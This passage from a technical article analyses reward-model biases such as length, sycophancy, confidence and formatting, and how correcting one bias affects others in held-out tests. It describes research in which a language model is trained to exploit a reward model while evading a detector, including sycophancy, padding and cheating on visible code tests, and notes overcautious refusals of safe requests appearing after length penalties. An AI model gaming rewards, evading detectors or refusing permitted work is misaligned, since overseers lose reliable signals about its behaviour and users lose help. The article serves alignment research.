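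Another language model labeled which responses endorsed the author. After the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt, the endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 108.9 to 140.0. The researchers also obtained a separate yes-or-no verdict on each conflict. Siding with the author in these verdicts was not reliably associated with length. The estimate was 15.0 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer.

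Sycophancy and length appear linked when sycophancy is measured with the labels, but show little connection when it is measured with the verdicts. The labeling itself may create part of the link. Criticizing someone takes words, especially with reasons and some sympathy, so a short response has less room for criticism and a judge may be more likely to read it as an endorsement. Corrections may also contain more hedging, which would link hedging to both sycophancy and length, but a difference in length alone can't establish that.

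The association matters even for reward models that don't respond to agreement. A penalty of 0.001 points per character, the baseline that the CIRM researchers used, would give a response that is 124.5 characters shorter an advantage of about 0.12 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that advantage would turn an even choice into a 53% preference for the endorsing response. A reward model that favors long answers would instead lean away from the endorsing response, so its length bias could hide a preference for agreement.

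Sycophancy and confidence don't always change together. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, a language model's stated confidence rose, but how often it abandoned correct answers under pressure didn't change significantly.

### A four-cell test of agreement and confidence

The most direct way to separate sycophancy from confidence bias is to vary agreement and confidence independently. Suppose a user writes, "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney." The four answers below each have ten words, so length can't explain differences between them.

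| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | I'm quite sure, and I know the capital is Sydney. | I'm not sure, but I think the capital is Sydney. |
| Corrects | I'm quite sure, and I know the capital is Canberra. | I'm not sure, but I think the capital is Canberra. |

Agreement is always wrong in this table, so a low score for the agreeing answers might reflect either the disagreement between Sydney and the facts or an indifference to the user's opinion. The evaluator should therefore score the same four answers after a neutral version of the question, without the user's guess. The effect of the guess is the change in Sydney's score relative to Canberra's. For each tone, the calculation is

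effect of the guess = [r(Sydney) − r(Canberra)] with the guess − [r(Sydney) − r(Canberra)] without it.

The invented scores below show how this works.

| Answer | Without the guess | User suggests Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, confident | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Canberra, hedged | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Sydney, confident | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sydney, hedged | −1.6 | −1.4 |

For confident answers, the guess changes the gap between Sydney and Canberra from −3.0 to −1.4, a gain of 1.6 points for Sydney. For hedged answers, the gap changes from −3.0 to −2.8, a gain of only 0.2. This reward model rewards agreement mainly when the answer sounds confident.

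Ordinary responses would often pair a confident agreement with a hedged correction. Comparing only those two gives a gap of −0.8, which is 2.2 points better for Sydney than the original gap of −3.0. The guess accounts for 1.6 of those points and the hedge on Canberra for the other 0.6. Without the other cells, an evaluator might attribute all 2.2 points to sycophancy.

Different results would lead to different decisions about families.

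| Pattern | Likely meaning | One family or two |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence raises every score, and the guess has no effect | Apparent sycophancy in ordinary responses comes from their tone | One: only the confidence bias is present |
| The guess raises Sydney's score, and tone has no effect | Apparent overconfidence comes from agreement | One: only sycophancy is present |
| Either feature raises the score, but having both adds little more | Both may trigger the same learned response | Probably one |
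| Both raise the score, and neither changes the other's effect | The effects add together | Two are plausible |
| The guess matters mainly when the answer is confident | The biases interact | Too entangled to withhold one without further tests |
| Hedging lowers Canberra's score and raises Sydney's, and the guess has no effect | The reward model handles both features properly | Neither bias is present |

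Additive effects of agreement and confidence don't prove that the reward model learned two separate responses, since a single internal feature could respond to both and sum their contributions. Training against one bias and measuring the other would provide a further check.

The evaluator should also score the four answers after a user correctly suggests Canberra. If that guess raises Canberra's score as much as the wrong guess raises Sydney's, the reward model favors agreement with the user whether or not the user is right. A real test would need many questions and several ways of expressing confidence, because a reward model might respond to one stock phrase and ignore others. It should also include matters of opinion, since sycophancy about opinions can differ from sycophancy about facts. People should judge those answers because opinion questions have no correct answer to check against.

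## Evidence from inside reward models

Edited pairs show how a score changes, but not which parts of the reward model produce the change. To identify those parts, researchers study the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt and a response. If a withheld bias depends on the same activations as a bias the model was trained against, correcting the trained bias will probably change the withheld one too, and the withheld bias may just be a variant of the trained one under a different name.

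### Finding a direction and removing it

The activations for one token at one layer are a list of numbers, often about 4,000, that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Fein and colleagues use the final layer's activations at the last token of a response. To locate length bias, they average these activations over wordy answers and over concise answers to the same questions, then subtract the concise average from the wordy one, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy. Dividing the difference by its size gives a difference-of-means direction, p, which has length 1 and points from concise answers toward wordy ones.

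They then remove the direction by projection. If h stands for the activations of any response, the corrected activations are

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends along p. The subtraction makes this product zero for every response, so the reward model can no longer use the direction p to tell wordy answers from concise ones.

Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the final activations, w · h. For these models, projecting out the direction p lowers the score by (w · p)(p · h). If a reward model represents length but gives it no weight, w · p is zero and the projection doesn't change the score. Finding a direction for a feature therefore doesn't show that the model has the bias. On the pairs used to define p, the projection reduces the average score gap between the two versions to exactly zero, whatever else differed between them, so testing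 whether the correction works requires other pairs.

### What overlap alone can produce

Suppose a developer uses projection to remove a direction u for the trained bias, and the withheld bias has a direction v, where u and v are unit vectors with cosine similarity 0.6. The projection turns v into v − 0.6u, whose component along v is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. An evaluator who measured the withheld bias along v would therefore find a 36% drop. The overlap between u and v explains the whole drop, so the drop is not evidence that the method works on unlisted biases.

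The effect on the score can be larger or smaller because it also depends on the reward model's weight on each direction. Moving one unit along v changes the score by w · v before the projection and by w · v − 0.6(w · u) after it. The table sets w · v to 1.

| Weight on the trained direction (w · u) | Effect of v on the score after removing u | Apparent change in the withheld bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | None |
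| 0.6 (the weights point along v) | 0.64 | 36% smaller |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% smaller |
| −0.5 | 1.30 | 30% larger |

The same cosine can therefore occur with a large improvement, no change or a worse bias. An evaluator can calculate the expected change from u, v and w before anyone corrects the model, then credit a projection method only for improvement beyond that change. For methods that retrain the whole reward model, the calculation is only a rough guide, because retraining can change the directions.

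### Biases that one direction removes

Fein and colleagues divide biases into two classes by how well projection, a simple linear correction, reduces them. Projection reduces the "low-complexity" biases (length, uncertainty and position) but works poorly on the "high-complexity" ones (sycophancy and model style).

The projection worked most clearly on uncertainty. Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points before the projection and raised it by 0.4 points afterward. For length, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. Results for position were mixed. On multiple-choice math, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

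The sycophancy direction separates answers that agree with the user's guess from answers that don't. After Fein and colleagues removed it from Skywork-Qwen-8B, the model followed wrong guesses on 16.0% of BigBench questions, down from 36.5%. But correct guesses also helped it less. With them, it corrected 16.8% of the answers it had previously got wrong, down from 57.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that agreement and useful information share a direction. However, a successful removal would have the same effect, because a model that ignores the user's guesses also ignores the correct ones. The removal failed more clearly for AllenAI-Llama-8B on math, where the model followed wrong guesses 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%.

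A bias can belong to the "high-complexity" class for two reasons. Its activations may not lie along one direction, or they may lie along one direction but carry information that a good reward model needs. Only the first reason concerns how the model represents the bias.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers check the two classes in a second way. They trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate two kinds of response, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what was left. If the bias lies along a single direction, the first classifier should do well and the second should be close to guessing. The table gives the range of AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) across the five reward models.

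| Bias | Class | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Low complexity | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Uncertainty | Low complexity | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | Low complexity | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | High complexity | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Model style | High complexity | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

Length and uncertainty mostly fit the prediction, but the boundary between the classes is hard to see in these numbers. Position in Skywork-Llama-8B goes from 0.642 to 0.516 and style in AllenAI-Llama-8B goes from 0.659 to 0.536, which is almost the same change, although the two biases belong to opposite classes. The sycophancy row differs from the others because it measures how well agreement with a wrong guess can be separated from agreement with a right one. A low value there suggests that the reward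 model represents both kinds of agreement alike. It doesn't show whether one direction separates agreement from disagreement, and that is the direction the projection was meant to remove.

Even if the classes held up perfectly, they would group biases by how hard they are to remove, not by whether they are related. Preferences for short answers, direct answers and the first option in a list are all fairly easy to remove, but there is no obvious reason why removing one should remove another. Difficulty also varies between reward models. After one projection, a classifier separating wordy from concise answers had an AUC of 0.770 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B but only 0.509, near chance, in AllenAI-Llama-8B. If ease of removal defined a family, length would belong to different families in these two models.

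The same paper provides an example of the scale problem described earlier. Removing the uncertainty direction from one of the Skywork models shrank its average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.22 points to 5.23, while its accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. This shrinkage alone could make a withheld bias measured in score points look about 74% smaller. Comparing how often the model prefers the biased version avoids this problem.

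### Neurons and sparse features

Another approach is to look for individual neurons rather than a direction, which combines the activations of thousands of them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures CIRM's five features on 500 benchmark examples. For each feature, it selects the neurons whose activations have the most positive and most negative correlations with that feature. CIRM then replaces these neurons' activations with their median values. It edits about 21,000 neurons (1.7%) in one reward model and about 1,900 (less than 0.1%) in another.

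Selecting neurons this way would inflate the count of neurons that two features share, so the count is not a simple test of whether the features belong together. Suppose a neuron responds only to length, with a correlation of 0.9, and length has a correlation of 0.8 with paragraph breaks. The neuron will then have a correlation of about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with paragraph breaks, and the method may select it for both features. The count would therefore include neurons that respond to only one feature but correlate with the other in the benchmark. Selecting neurons on edited pairs, where only the paragraph breaks change, would give a fairer count.

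The CIRM researchers suspect that their corrections interact, which might explain the loss of accuracy on paragraph breaks described earlier, but they leave this to future work. The corrections may interact because they share neurons, but corrections to separate neurons can also interact in later layers. In a separate analysis, the correction for paragraph breaks improved the language models trained with the reward model.

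*SteerRM* uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the dictionary is meant to separate them. The researchers compared 500 Markdown answers with plain-text copies and scored each feature by how much more active it was on the Markdown version, divided by how much this difference varied between pairs. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero and converted the result back into ordinary activations.

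Most of the 100 best candidates for formatting features were in layers 1 to 3 of the reward model. Later layers could contain others, because the researchers searched only layers 0 to 9. The autoencoders came from the base language model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly. CIRM's neurons are also mostly in early layers, but its five features include overlap with the question as well as bold text. Two biases being in the same layers is therefore weak evidence that they are related.

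The paper also reports that formatting features transfer from one reward model to another. Its six main reward models all descend from Llama 3.1 8B or that model's instruction-tuned version, so they probably inherited much of their ability to detect Markdown. Evidence about formatting in one reward model may therefore apply to related models, but an evaluator would still need to check each one for the bias itself, because two models can detect the same markup and reward it differently.

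These results can't show whether bold text and lists form one family, partly because of how *SteerRM* scores features. Suppose half of the Markdown answers contain lists. A feature that is twice as active on those answers and inactive on the rest has the same average as a feature that is equally active on all of them, but it varies much more, so it scores lower. The method therefore favors features that respond to markup in general and tends to miss those specific to lists or bold text. To look for a difference, the researchers could measure the ten selected features on pairs that differ only in bold text, then on pairs that differ only in list markers.

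### Length and sycophancy in the same region

The strongest published evidence for an unexpected shared representation concerns length and sycophancy. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a detector, and trained the detector to recognize exploits from the reward model's activations. The detector's training data consisted of preferred responses from a human preference dataset, labeled as genuine, and the language model's own outputs, labeled as exploits.

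The researchers studied three kinds of exploit: sycophancy, where the language model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees; length, where it writes too much; and code gaming, where it cheats on visible tests instead of solving the programming problem. When they plotted the reward model's activations, sycophantic and overlong responses occupied "nearly identical regions", with code gaming in a separate cluster nearby. The researchers suggest that sycophancy and length may both manipulate surface signs of helpfulness.

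They then trained on one kind of exploit and tested on the others in three ways. First, they measured how much the language model's exploitation spread to the other kinds. Second, they measured how well a detector worked on an exploit it hadn't seen. Third, they used the detector to correct scores during training, multiplying each score by A² or A³, where A is the detector's estimated probability that the response is genuine. With A², a response that the detector gives a 50% probability of being genuine keeps a quarter of its score. The percentages below compare each result with the one from training on the tested exploit itself.

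| Trained on | Tested on | Spread of exploitation | Detector AUC | Reduction from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Sycophancy | 15% | 0.75 | 89% |
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 62% | 0.62 | 52% |
| Sycophancy | Length | 61% | 0.77 | 91% |
| Code gaming | Length | 53% | 0.59 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 42% | 0.58 | 31% |
| Length | Code gaming | 32% | 0.55 | 23% |

The detector results are consistent with the plot. Detectors trained on the same exploit they were tested on scored 0.82 for sycophancy and 0.79 for length, so swapping the two detectors lowers the scores only slightly. The correction results also fit the plot, and more cautious training in general does not fully explain them. An ordinary penalty for drifting from the original language model, which uses no detector, achieved 41% of the full reduction for sycophancy, 43% for length and 31% for code gaming.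 Corrections trained on code gaming did only slightly better than this penalty, while those trained on length and applied to sycophancy, or the reverse, did about twice as well as the penalty.

The spread of exploitation doesn't fit the same explanation. Training the language model to exploit length raised its sycophancy rate only from 36.2% to 41.8%, but training it on code gaming raised the rate to 58.7%. If exploiting length worked through the same features as sycophancy, length training should have had the larger effect. These rates may measure what the language model learned rather than what the reward model represents. Cheating on tests might teach a general habit of seeking reward, whereas padding answers might teach only padding. Evaluators should therefore give more weight to the detector results when deciding how to divide a reward model's biases.

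Those results could have other explanations. Code gaming may form its own cluster because its responses are programs and the others are mostly prose. The detector could also have learned to recognize who wrote a response, since the genuine examples came from a dataset and the exploits from one language model. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for both from the same distribution, which prevents the detector from relying on topic, but it could still rely on authorship. Fein and colleagues separated model styles in final-layer activations with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, so recognizing the writer might be enough to reach 0.75.

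The detector might also have learned to recognize low quality. The researchers partly addressed this by testing it on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that all had high scores. It gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.82 and the exploits 0.19, so its output didn't just track the reward model's score. But the exploits were still worse answers, and a general signal of bad answers would transfer between biases. For example, suppose sycophantic exploits differ from genuine responses equally in agreement and quality, and overlong exploits differ equally in length and quality. If the reward model represents agreement, length and quality independently, the difference directions for the two exploits would have a cosine of 0.5, entirely because both include quality.

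The personal-advice data described earlier give no reason to expect the overlap in ordinary responses, because the responses that endorsed the user were shorter. A better test would run the sycophancy detector on responses that are neither sycophantic nor long, including good answers from the same language model and bad answers with unrelated faults, such as irrelevance. The detector would be detecting that model's writing if it flagged the good answers, and poor quality if it flagged only the bad ones.

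### From a shared direction to a shared family

A difference-of-means direction contains every average difference between the two sets of responses that define it, intended or not. For their length direction, Fein and colleagues produced the wordy answers with an instruction to give more explanation, thorough detail in each step and additional context, so the direction probably combines length with detail.

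Suppose a reward model represents length and detail independently, and a set of edited pairs increases both equally. The "length" direction computed from these pairs lies halfway between the two. A detail direction from well-matched pairs would have a cosine of about 0.71 with it, and removing the "length" direction would halve the detail component. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that length and detail are one family, even though the overlap came entirely from the rewriting instruction. Accidental differences can also hide a real overlap. If pairs for one bias come from math and pairs for the other from cooking, each direction may include a component specific to its subject, which lowers the cosine.

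Better pairs reduce both problems. The padded and detailed answers from the exercise example have the same number of words, so the difference between them gives a direction for detail without added length. Similarly, in the four-cell design for agreement and confidence, averaging the agreeing answers across both tones and subtracting the average of the correcting answers cancels any constant effect of tone.

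The evaluator also needs reference values for the cosine. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, but this is too low a bar. With a cosine of 0.1, removing one direction takes away only 1% of the other's squared length, even though 0.1 is well above the random value. A more useful upper reference is the cosine between two directions for the same bias, built from different data. Fein and colleagues could compute this for length, because they built one direction from math answers and another from the longest and shortest responses to general instructions. If those two directions had a cosine of 0.6, then a cosine of 0.6 between length and detail would be as high as one could expect if length and detail were the same bias. Directions for unrelated edits, such as changing British spelling to American, would provide the lower reference.

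A high cosine would not show that the reward model uses the shared part. For a similar reason, Lamparth and colleagues call corrections that subtract a feature's estimated contribution associational, because they remove a statistical reliance that may differ from the feature's causal effect. The evaluator can check whether the model uses the shared part by removing the trained direction and scoring edited pairs that differ only in the withheld feature. If the reward model prefers the biased version as often as before, the two biases can count as separate in a held-out test even if they share much of their representation.

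## What correcting one bias does to the others

Transfer is the change in one bias caused by training against another. One way to measure it is to remove a direction and rescore edited pairs. If training against bias A barely changes bias B, B seems like a reasonable bias to withhold from training, although each possible result has more than one explanation.

| After training against A | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
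|---|---|---|
| B shrinks | The reward model has one learned response to both | The method reduces most biases, the training pairs also varied B, or all score gaps shrank |
| B stays the same | The two are separate | The method is narrow even within a family, B was small to begin with, or the test used too few pairs |
| B grows | A had been hiding B, or the reward model now relies on B instead | The correction went too far, or the test measured total association |

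The first row causes the most trouble for a held-out test. A method that works on unlisted biases should shrink B even if B is unrelated to A. But B would also shrink if it were just a relabeled variant of A, so a developer can't tell from that result alone whether the method works on unlisted biases.

### Telling a shared bias from a strong method

Testing more biases helps separate the two explanations. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a reward model against one bias at a time, then measures how much less often it prefers the biased version of a response. The invented figures below are reductions in percentage points.

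| Trained against | Padding | Wordy openings | Lists | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 20 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Wordy openings | 15 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Lists | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Agreement with the user | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Every run reduces every bias by at least 4 points, so training in general probably accounts for that much. Correcting either padding or wordy openings reduces the other by 15 or 16 points. The extra 11 or so points are the evidence that the two belong in the same family. An evaluator who saw only the 16-point reduction couldn't have known how much of it came from training in general.

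This comparison fails if the method generalizes very well. If every run reduced every bias by 18 points, the table would show a single family, even if the reward model had four separate biases. An evaluator who defined families using the method under test would merge every bias it generalizes to, leaving no separate family to withhold from training. It is safer to define the families with a narrow method, such as brief fine-tuning on closely matched edited pairs, and then use them to test the method that is meant to generalize.

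Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Training a reward model against invented details of all kinds would probably remove its preference for invented quotations, but training it only against invented quotations might leave its preference for other invented details. Training against the narrower bias therefore makes the test harder, and an evaluator should measure transfer in both directions.

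None of the reward model studies discussed so far publishes a full table of results from training on each bias and testing on every other. Beigi and colleagues come closest by cross-testing three exploits, but they study a language model and a detector instead of a retrained reward model.

### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues had most of what such a table needs. For each of their five biases, they took training pairs in which neither response showed the bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They then fine-tuned four reward models to prefer the original chosen response, using 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per bias.

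The paper appears to score each retrained model only on the bias it was retrained to correct. The fall in average miscalibration described earlier therefore summarizes five direct corrections and does not measure transfer. The slight increases in structure and sycophancy likewise followed direct attempts to correct those biases, so they are not side effects of correcting another bias. The confidence intervals also make those increases less worrying.

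| Bias | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two intervals exclude zero. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, which may be right, but the increases may also be due to chance.

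They also trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. Training against length alone had produced almost the same reduction with twice as many length pairs. Perhaps 500 length pairs are enough, or perhaps the jargon and vagueness pairs also reduced the length bias, which is plausible because the sample edit for length adds technical terms. Training on 500 length pairs alone would help to decide between these explanations.

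The reported results for the combined model cover only the three biases it was trained on. Scoring it on structure and sycophancy as well would have provided a small held-out test with little extra work, since the edited pairs and human judgments already existed.

GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response in each new training pair, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's rewriting along with the bias. This is mostly not a problem in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in those tests. But if someone extended this work into a full table using tests that compared rewrites with untouched originals, all five biases could appear to shrink together for this reason alone.

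### A length correction that affected refusals

Correcting one bias through the training data can also affect others. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) debiased a reward model by reweighting its training pairs. The goal was for the model to do better on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, and to rely less on style in the Easy split, where the correct answer has the more attractive style.

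To find the weights, the researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and recorded each copy's errors on each training pair and each split. If copies that do better on a given pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They estimated this effect for 74,508 pairs, solved for the weights that would move accuracy on the splits in the desired directions, and retrained. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

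Averaged over five training runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard split and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy split. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points, although the researchers had consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings.

The researchers conclude that the reweighting wasn't really acting on formatting separately from length, even though RM-Bench varies both. Pairs tended to lose weight when the chosen response was much longer (a correlation of −0.23) and, more weakly, when it had more bullets (−0.07). Among pairs of similar length, the correlation with bullets disappeared.

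The Hard average can't show whether the correction transferred and reduced the formatting bias too. It combines three comparisons, and only one of them is between answers that differ in markup but not in level of detail. If that comparison hadn't changed and the other two had each improved by 21.3 points, the average gain would still be 14.2 points.

As a side effect, the correction lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy split for safe requests, which a model should answer instead of refusing. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The correction had lowered these pairs' average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on the Hard split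 remained.

These pairs had apparently taught the reward model to prefer longer responses and to prefer answers over refusals. Reducing their weight weakened both preferences. A transfer figure alone would have shown a connection between length and refusals, but the second retraining also showed where most of that connection came from.

It is less clear that the reward model acquired a new bias toward refusals. On the Hard split for the same requests, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%, which a general bias toward refusals wouldn't explain. The model may have started to favor the shorter response, which is usually the refusal on the Easy split. If so, an evaluator who had held out "refusing safe requests" as a new family would have been measuring length again, at least partly.

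A second set of weights, with separate goals for each subject area, nearly removed the side effect. Easy accuracy on safe requests fell by 1.7 points. But the gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

### A length penalty and a more confident language model

So far the transfer has been inside the reward model, measured on fixed responses. Lamparth and colleagues looked for it in a language model trained with a corrected reward. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, and used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to score its responses to prompts from a general instruction dataset. From each score they subtracted

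λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran 600 training steps for each setting with four random seeds, making twelve runs.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
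| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after the user pushes back | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8, the language model also stated higher confidence and gave many more wrong answers to trivia questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

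Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a developer corrects one bias and optimization exploits a correlated one instead. They cite an earlier finding from *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) that reducing a vision model's reliance on one shortcut, such as the background of a picture, can increase its reliance on others.

The run is good evidence that a length penalty can harm qualities other than length, but weaker evidence that a bias toward confidence replaced the bias toward length. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy widened by 19 points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. That makes sense,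 but they didn't test whether confidence had more influence on the scores of the new responses, and they didn't count refusals. They also used only one language model, one reward model and one training dataset.

The correction left the reward model unchanged and only subtracted a function of length from its score. At any fixed length, confidence therefore affected the score exactly as much at λ = 8 as at λ = 0. The language model's confidence rose even though the reward model's confidence bias stayed the same. This matters for defining bias families because such transfer shows that length and confidence are linked in the responses a language model can produce, but doesn't show that the reward model has one learned response to both.

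### Whether the run separates confidence from sycophancy

Confidence rose in these runs and sycophancy didn't change significantly, but that may not put them in different families. Lamparth and colleagues say sycophancy had little room to increase, because the language model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers before any training when the user pushed back.

Limited headroom probably isn't the whole problem, since a rate of 65% could still rise by 35 points. The measurement is also imprecise. The rate was 58% at λ = 0 and 60% at λ = 8, each with a margin of about 6 points. If the two estimates are independent, the true change could range from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10. A rise of 4 points, the size of the change in confidence, would have gone unnoticed.

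The test also covers only one kind of sycophancy, backing down when challenged. Nothing in the run measures praise or agreement with opinions. A language model that has become more confident might back down less often, which could offset an increase from some other cause.

The result is compatible with two families but adds little support for them. The edited pairs described earlier are stronger evidence that reward models can show either bias when the other feature is absent.

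### Why fixed responses can't reveal a relocated bias

An evaluator might hope to catch substitution by scoring a larger and more varied audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can't work in general. When a developer optimizes a language model against a reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the original language model, the best possible result makes each response more or less likely according to

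new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The outcome therefore depends on which responses the original language model tends to write, and an audit set need not resemble them.

The proof uses a reward model whose score is the sum of three features, here called length, confidence and true quality. The correction removes length from the score. The three features are uncorrelated on the audit set, so the correction looks perfect there. But in the original language model's responses, length may be correlated with the other two. Removing it then changes average confidence by −(covariance of length and confidence)/β, and average quality by −(covariance of length and quality)/β. The table shows the proof's four cases with β set to 1, using 0.1 for a small positive number.

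| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the original language model. The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same, so every score computed from them is too, including benchmark accuracy and direct reliance on each feature. Even knowing the true quality of every audit response wouldn't help distinguish the rows.

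However, an evaluator who knows β can estimate the outcome by reweighting the audit set's responses with the formula, if the original language model wrote all of them. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimization favors responses that the original model rarely writes.

In a held-out test, an evaluator should report the direction of each change along with its label, because the definition of bias substitution counts any change in another listed bias, whether up or down. Confidence falls in the row with that label, which might please a developer if confidence were the withheld family. In this simple model, confidence would rise, as it did in the length-penalty runs, only if its covariance with length were negative, as it would be if longer responses contained more hedging.

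### What measuring after optimization adds

A second theorem in the same paper shows that an evaluator can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing the policy-induced distributions with and without the correction. These distributions describe the responses the language model produces after optimization. The comparison gives the change in true quality and in each of the other listed biases. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run, or picking the highest-scoring of several responses, with at least two original language models from different model families. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

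Their own test of a published length correction shows how much the choice of responses can matter. The correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all the responses to a set of general instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 responses only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, that average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models switched from favoring long responses to favoring short ones. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, using the corrected scores to pick answers lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 71.5% to 67.9%.

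Fein and colleagues' projection did better in the same comparison, bringing the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and improving the selected responses for four of them. An evaluator who looked only at pooled correlations would not have seen that the two corrections behave differently within prompts.

Published work rarely includes this kind of check. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had gone away without being replaced. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting two failures that Lamparth and colleagues found themselves. Another twelve reported better quality after optimization but didn't track the other biases needed to rule out a replacement. None measured confidence after optimization, even though a length correction seems likely to affect it.

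Measuring after optimization covers only the features on the evaluator's list, so a good result can show at most what the researchers call "no substitution within the measured panel". It also compares averages, so if a language model started agreeing more with users' opinions and less with their factual mistakes, its average sycophancy might not change.

A panel that measures only length, confidence and sycophancy would miss a change in refusals. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study in which Miao and colleagues applied a similar length penalty to three other language models and found that the remaining exploitation took the form of overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues didn't measure how common the refusals were without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them. Still, refusals also changed in *Patterning in Practice*, and they tend to be short, so anyone correcting length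 should probably measure them too.

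## How finely to divide biases for a held-out test

A table of transfer results shows how strongly two biases are linked, but an evaluator still has to decide how weak the link must be for one to count as new. Researchers who train image classifiers to cope with blurred or noisy pictures faced this problem earlier and measured how much published results depend on that decision.

### Withheld distortions in image recognition

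Researchers commonly make image classifiers robust by randomly altering the training images, for example by shifting or recoloring them. They then test the classifiers on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 distortions such as motion blur, noise and fog. To keep the test fair, they usually exclude from training any alteration that also appears in the benchmark.

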